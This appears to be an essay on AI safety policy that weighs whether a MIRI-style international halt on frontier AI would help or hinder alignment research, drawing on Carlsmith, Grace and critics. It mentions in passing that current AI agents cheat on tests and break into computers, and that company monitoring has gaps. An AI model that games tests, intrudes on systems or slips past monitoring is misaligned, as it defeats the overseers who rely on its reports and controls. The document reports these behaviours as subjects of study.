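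So the objection depends on something close to Belrose's pessimism about theoretical work, and probably on a sudden improvement in hardware too. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on AI chips to prevent such an improvement.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith roughly estimates how fast research would have to reduce the danger to justify delay. He notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve that yearly reduction for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

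Safety research also keeps some of its value when only one developer stops, because that developer's work could still make a rival's system safer. Grace built a simple model of two rivals in which half the benefit of one side's safety work passes to the other. In one version, the rival spends nothing on safety, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other side still does best by putting everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Grace warns that the models are flawed and that the results change with the numbers.

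### What MIRI's agreement would allow

A halt that ends only when alignment is solved requires people to work on alignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a halt lasting until the field has justified confidence that progress can safely resume, perhaps after decades of dedicated research. In an online discussion of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a reader rejected the complaint that it has no exit plan, because its governing body could decide whether development could safely resume once people began producing credible safety cases. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe, so somebody would have to do the research behind it.

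The draft leaves researchers a fair amount to study. Existing models would remain in use, so people could test them, examine their internal workings and try new ways of prompting them. They could also run small training experiments without permission. Scher and colleagues would also allow exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, though the United States or China could veto an exception.

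This partly answers Belrose, and more so the later a halt begins. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, while a halt in late 2026 would leave them with agents that can work for hours, cheat on tests and break into computers. They would have enough misbehaviour to investigate for years, though they still couldn't study behaviour that appears only in stronger systems.

New training methods would be much harder to study. Mid-sized training runs could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would treat a new technique as evidence of forbidden research. An alignment researcher who invented a better way to train models would have to get it approved before trying it at that scale. The draft also restricts any improvement in general-purpose training that significantly raises a model's abilities. Belrose argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. If she is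 right, regulators would often have to decide whether a proposal was mainly about safety.

Scher and colleagues don't list alignment among the kinds of research that the draft agreement restricts, or among their examples of research to encourage, which include drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips and controlling research, but none for alignment. Its director could create one, and governments could fund the work separately. But as drafted, the agreement would protect time for alignment research while doing little to ensure that anyone did it.

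The biggest disagreement is about using AI to do the research. Carlsmith considers this the most important use of a halt, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. The halt would then have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if companies became far more cautious, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They expect early AIs to be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and think stronger ones would be more likely to be misaligned. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research at all.

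That would exclude the assistants Carlsmith most wants to use. Models that already help with AI research could stay in service, but then governments would have to let them work on alignment while stopping them from improving AI in general. Carlsmith adds that countries may be unable to share some safety findings without revealing valuable secrets about how their models work. He still thinks that a halt of a few years is feasible and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

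### MIRI's change of priorities

MIRI has cut back its own technical safety research, which is roughly the effect critics fear its message will have on the field. After years of technical research, it turned to communication and policy in 2024. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, states the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team, commenting on a post by Roko, wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

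MIRI justified the change with a worry about time, not a claim that alignment is impossible. It hoped that agreements between governments could halt frontier AI long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. On that view, the best way to help alignment research is to get it more time. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down AI. The same commenter wondered whether staff hired for technical skill and optimism about alignment would be good at politics.

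The loss to alignment research depends on what MIRI's researchers would otherwise have achieved. It may be small, since MIRI says its earlier programme had not succeeded. Some of the new work is also technical. The technical governance team that MIRI set up wrote the draft agreement and studies, for example, how inspectors could tell what a chip is being used for.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than MIRI's official strategy. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 post reporting that both believe humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would use a halt to make people more intelligent, then leave the problem to those people. Their position complicates the idea that a claim about present methods makes research more valuable. If present methods include present human intelligence, the claim makes neuroscience and genetics more valuable and most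 current alignment research less valuable.

Carlsmith thinks abandoning alignment research is a mistake. He expects it would take more than a decade to learn how to enhance human intelligence, produce the enhanced people and have them do the research. Such people might also seek power for themselves. Another route is to copy a human brain into a computer, where it could run faster and in many copies, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this. He sees many realistic scenarios, with and without a halt, in which alignment research improves humanity's chances. Someone would need to be highly confident that only a ban lasting decades could save humanity to have good reason to abandon that research. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, so Yudkowsky may not be quite that confident.

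### The charge of cover

Some opponents of AI development also complain that safety research protects the companies from criticism. Cappelen and colleagues describe part of the mechanism, in which AI that seems safe attracts more money and the money brings dangerous AI sooner. Safety research can also make a product easier to sell, as RLHF did, and bring talented people into the industry. Grace observes that many people who worried about AI safety went on to work on AI capabilities, and that some now run the companies doing that work.

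People who take such jobs often argue that they can push for safer choices from inside. Grace is sceptical. If a superintelligence would kill everyone because nobody can give it acceptable goals, it matters very little whether the person who switches it on means well. But she admits that reality is more complicated, and that she would still give up a lot to be in the room herself and try.

The charge is strongest against research that mainly reassures people, such as a safety test that a dangerous model could easily pass, and much weaker against research that finds faults. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of their own models' misbehaviour, which campaigners for a halt have used ever since. An outside researcher who shows that a company's monitoring has gaps does little to make that company look safe.

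The charge also assumes that companies would slow down if they had less safety research to point to. Another reader of Cappelen and colleagues' paper doubted this, noting that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising alignment method. If so, ending the research would make the systems less safe without slowing the race. Companies probably differ on this, since one that sells mainly to banks and hospitals may need good safety research to win customers, while one that competes on price may not.

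If AI cannot be controlled, all research presented as a way to control it is misleading, and the charge of providing cover for continued development applies to nearly all of that research. If present methods fail but others might work, the same laboratory might do one project that hides the problem and another that helps solve it.

### People and money

If claims of futility were driving people out of safety research, the number of researchers should have fallen, or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. The available figures are poor. A rough estimate from early 2026, made partly with chatbots, puts all AI safety work since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many people a strict count of full-time safety researchers leaves out. A few hundred people could easily have left without it showing in figures this rough.

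The AI safety field has expanded since about 2021, however, while Yudkowsky's pessimism became widely known and MIRI turned to politics. This is evidence that the pessimism did not drive away many researchers, but it doesn't rule out a small loss, since the field might have grown faster without it. Rapid progress in AI was also drawing people in, and nobody can separate the two effects by looking at the field's total size.

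Alarming claims also draw people into safety research. Grace credits Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early writers with persuading many people, including her, to worry about AI. Some of those people became safety researchers, so an assessment of MIRI's message should count the people it brought in as well as those it discouraged. The two experts in the debate over "death with dignity" were discouraged, but both had entered the field because they took the danger seriously.

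A better test would follow individuals, asking researchers who leave alignment work why they left and what they did next, and asking students who considered the field why they chose something else. It should separate people who gave up from people who moved to policy, because an advocate of a halt would consider policy work a good use of their time.

There is even less evidence about how the claim affects funding. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of that year that it had about two years of reserves and was uncertain about future funding. The report came only months after its change of strategy, and one organisation's accounts can't show whether donors who hear that alignment is nearly hopeless give less to alignment research, give more to campaigns for a halt, or stop giving.
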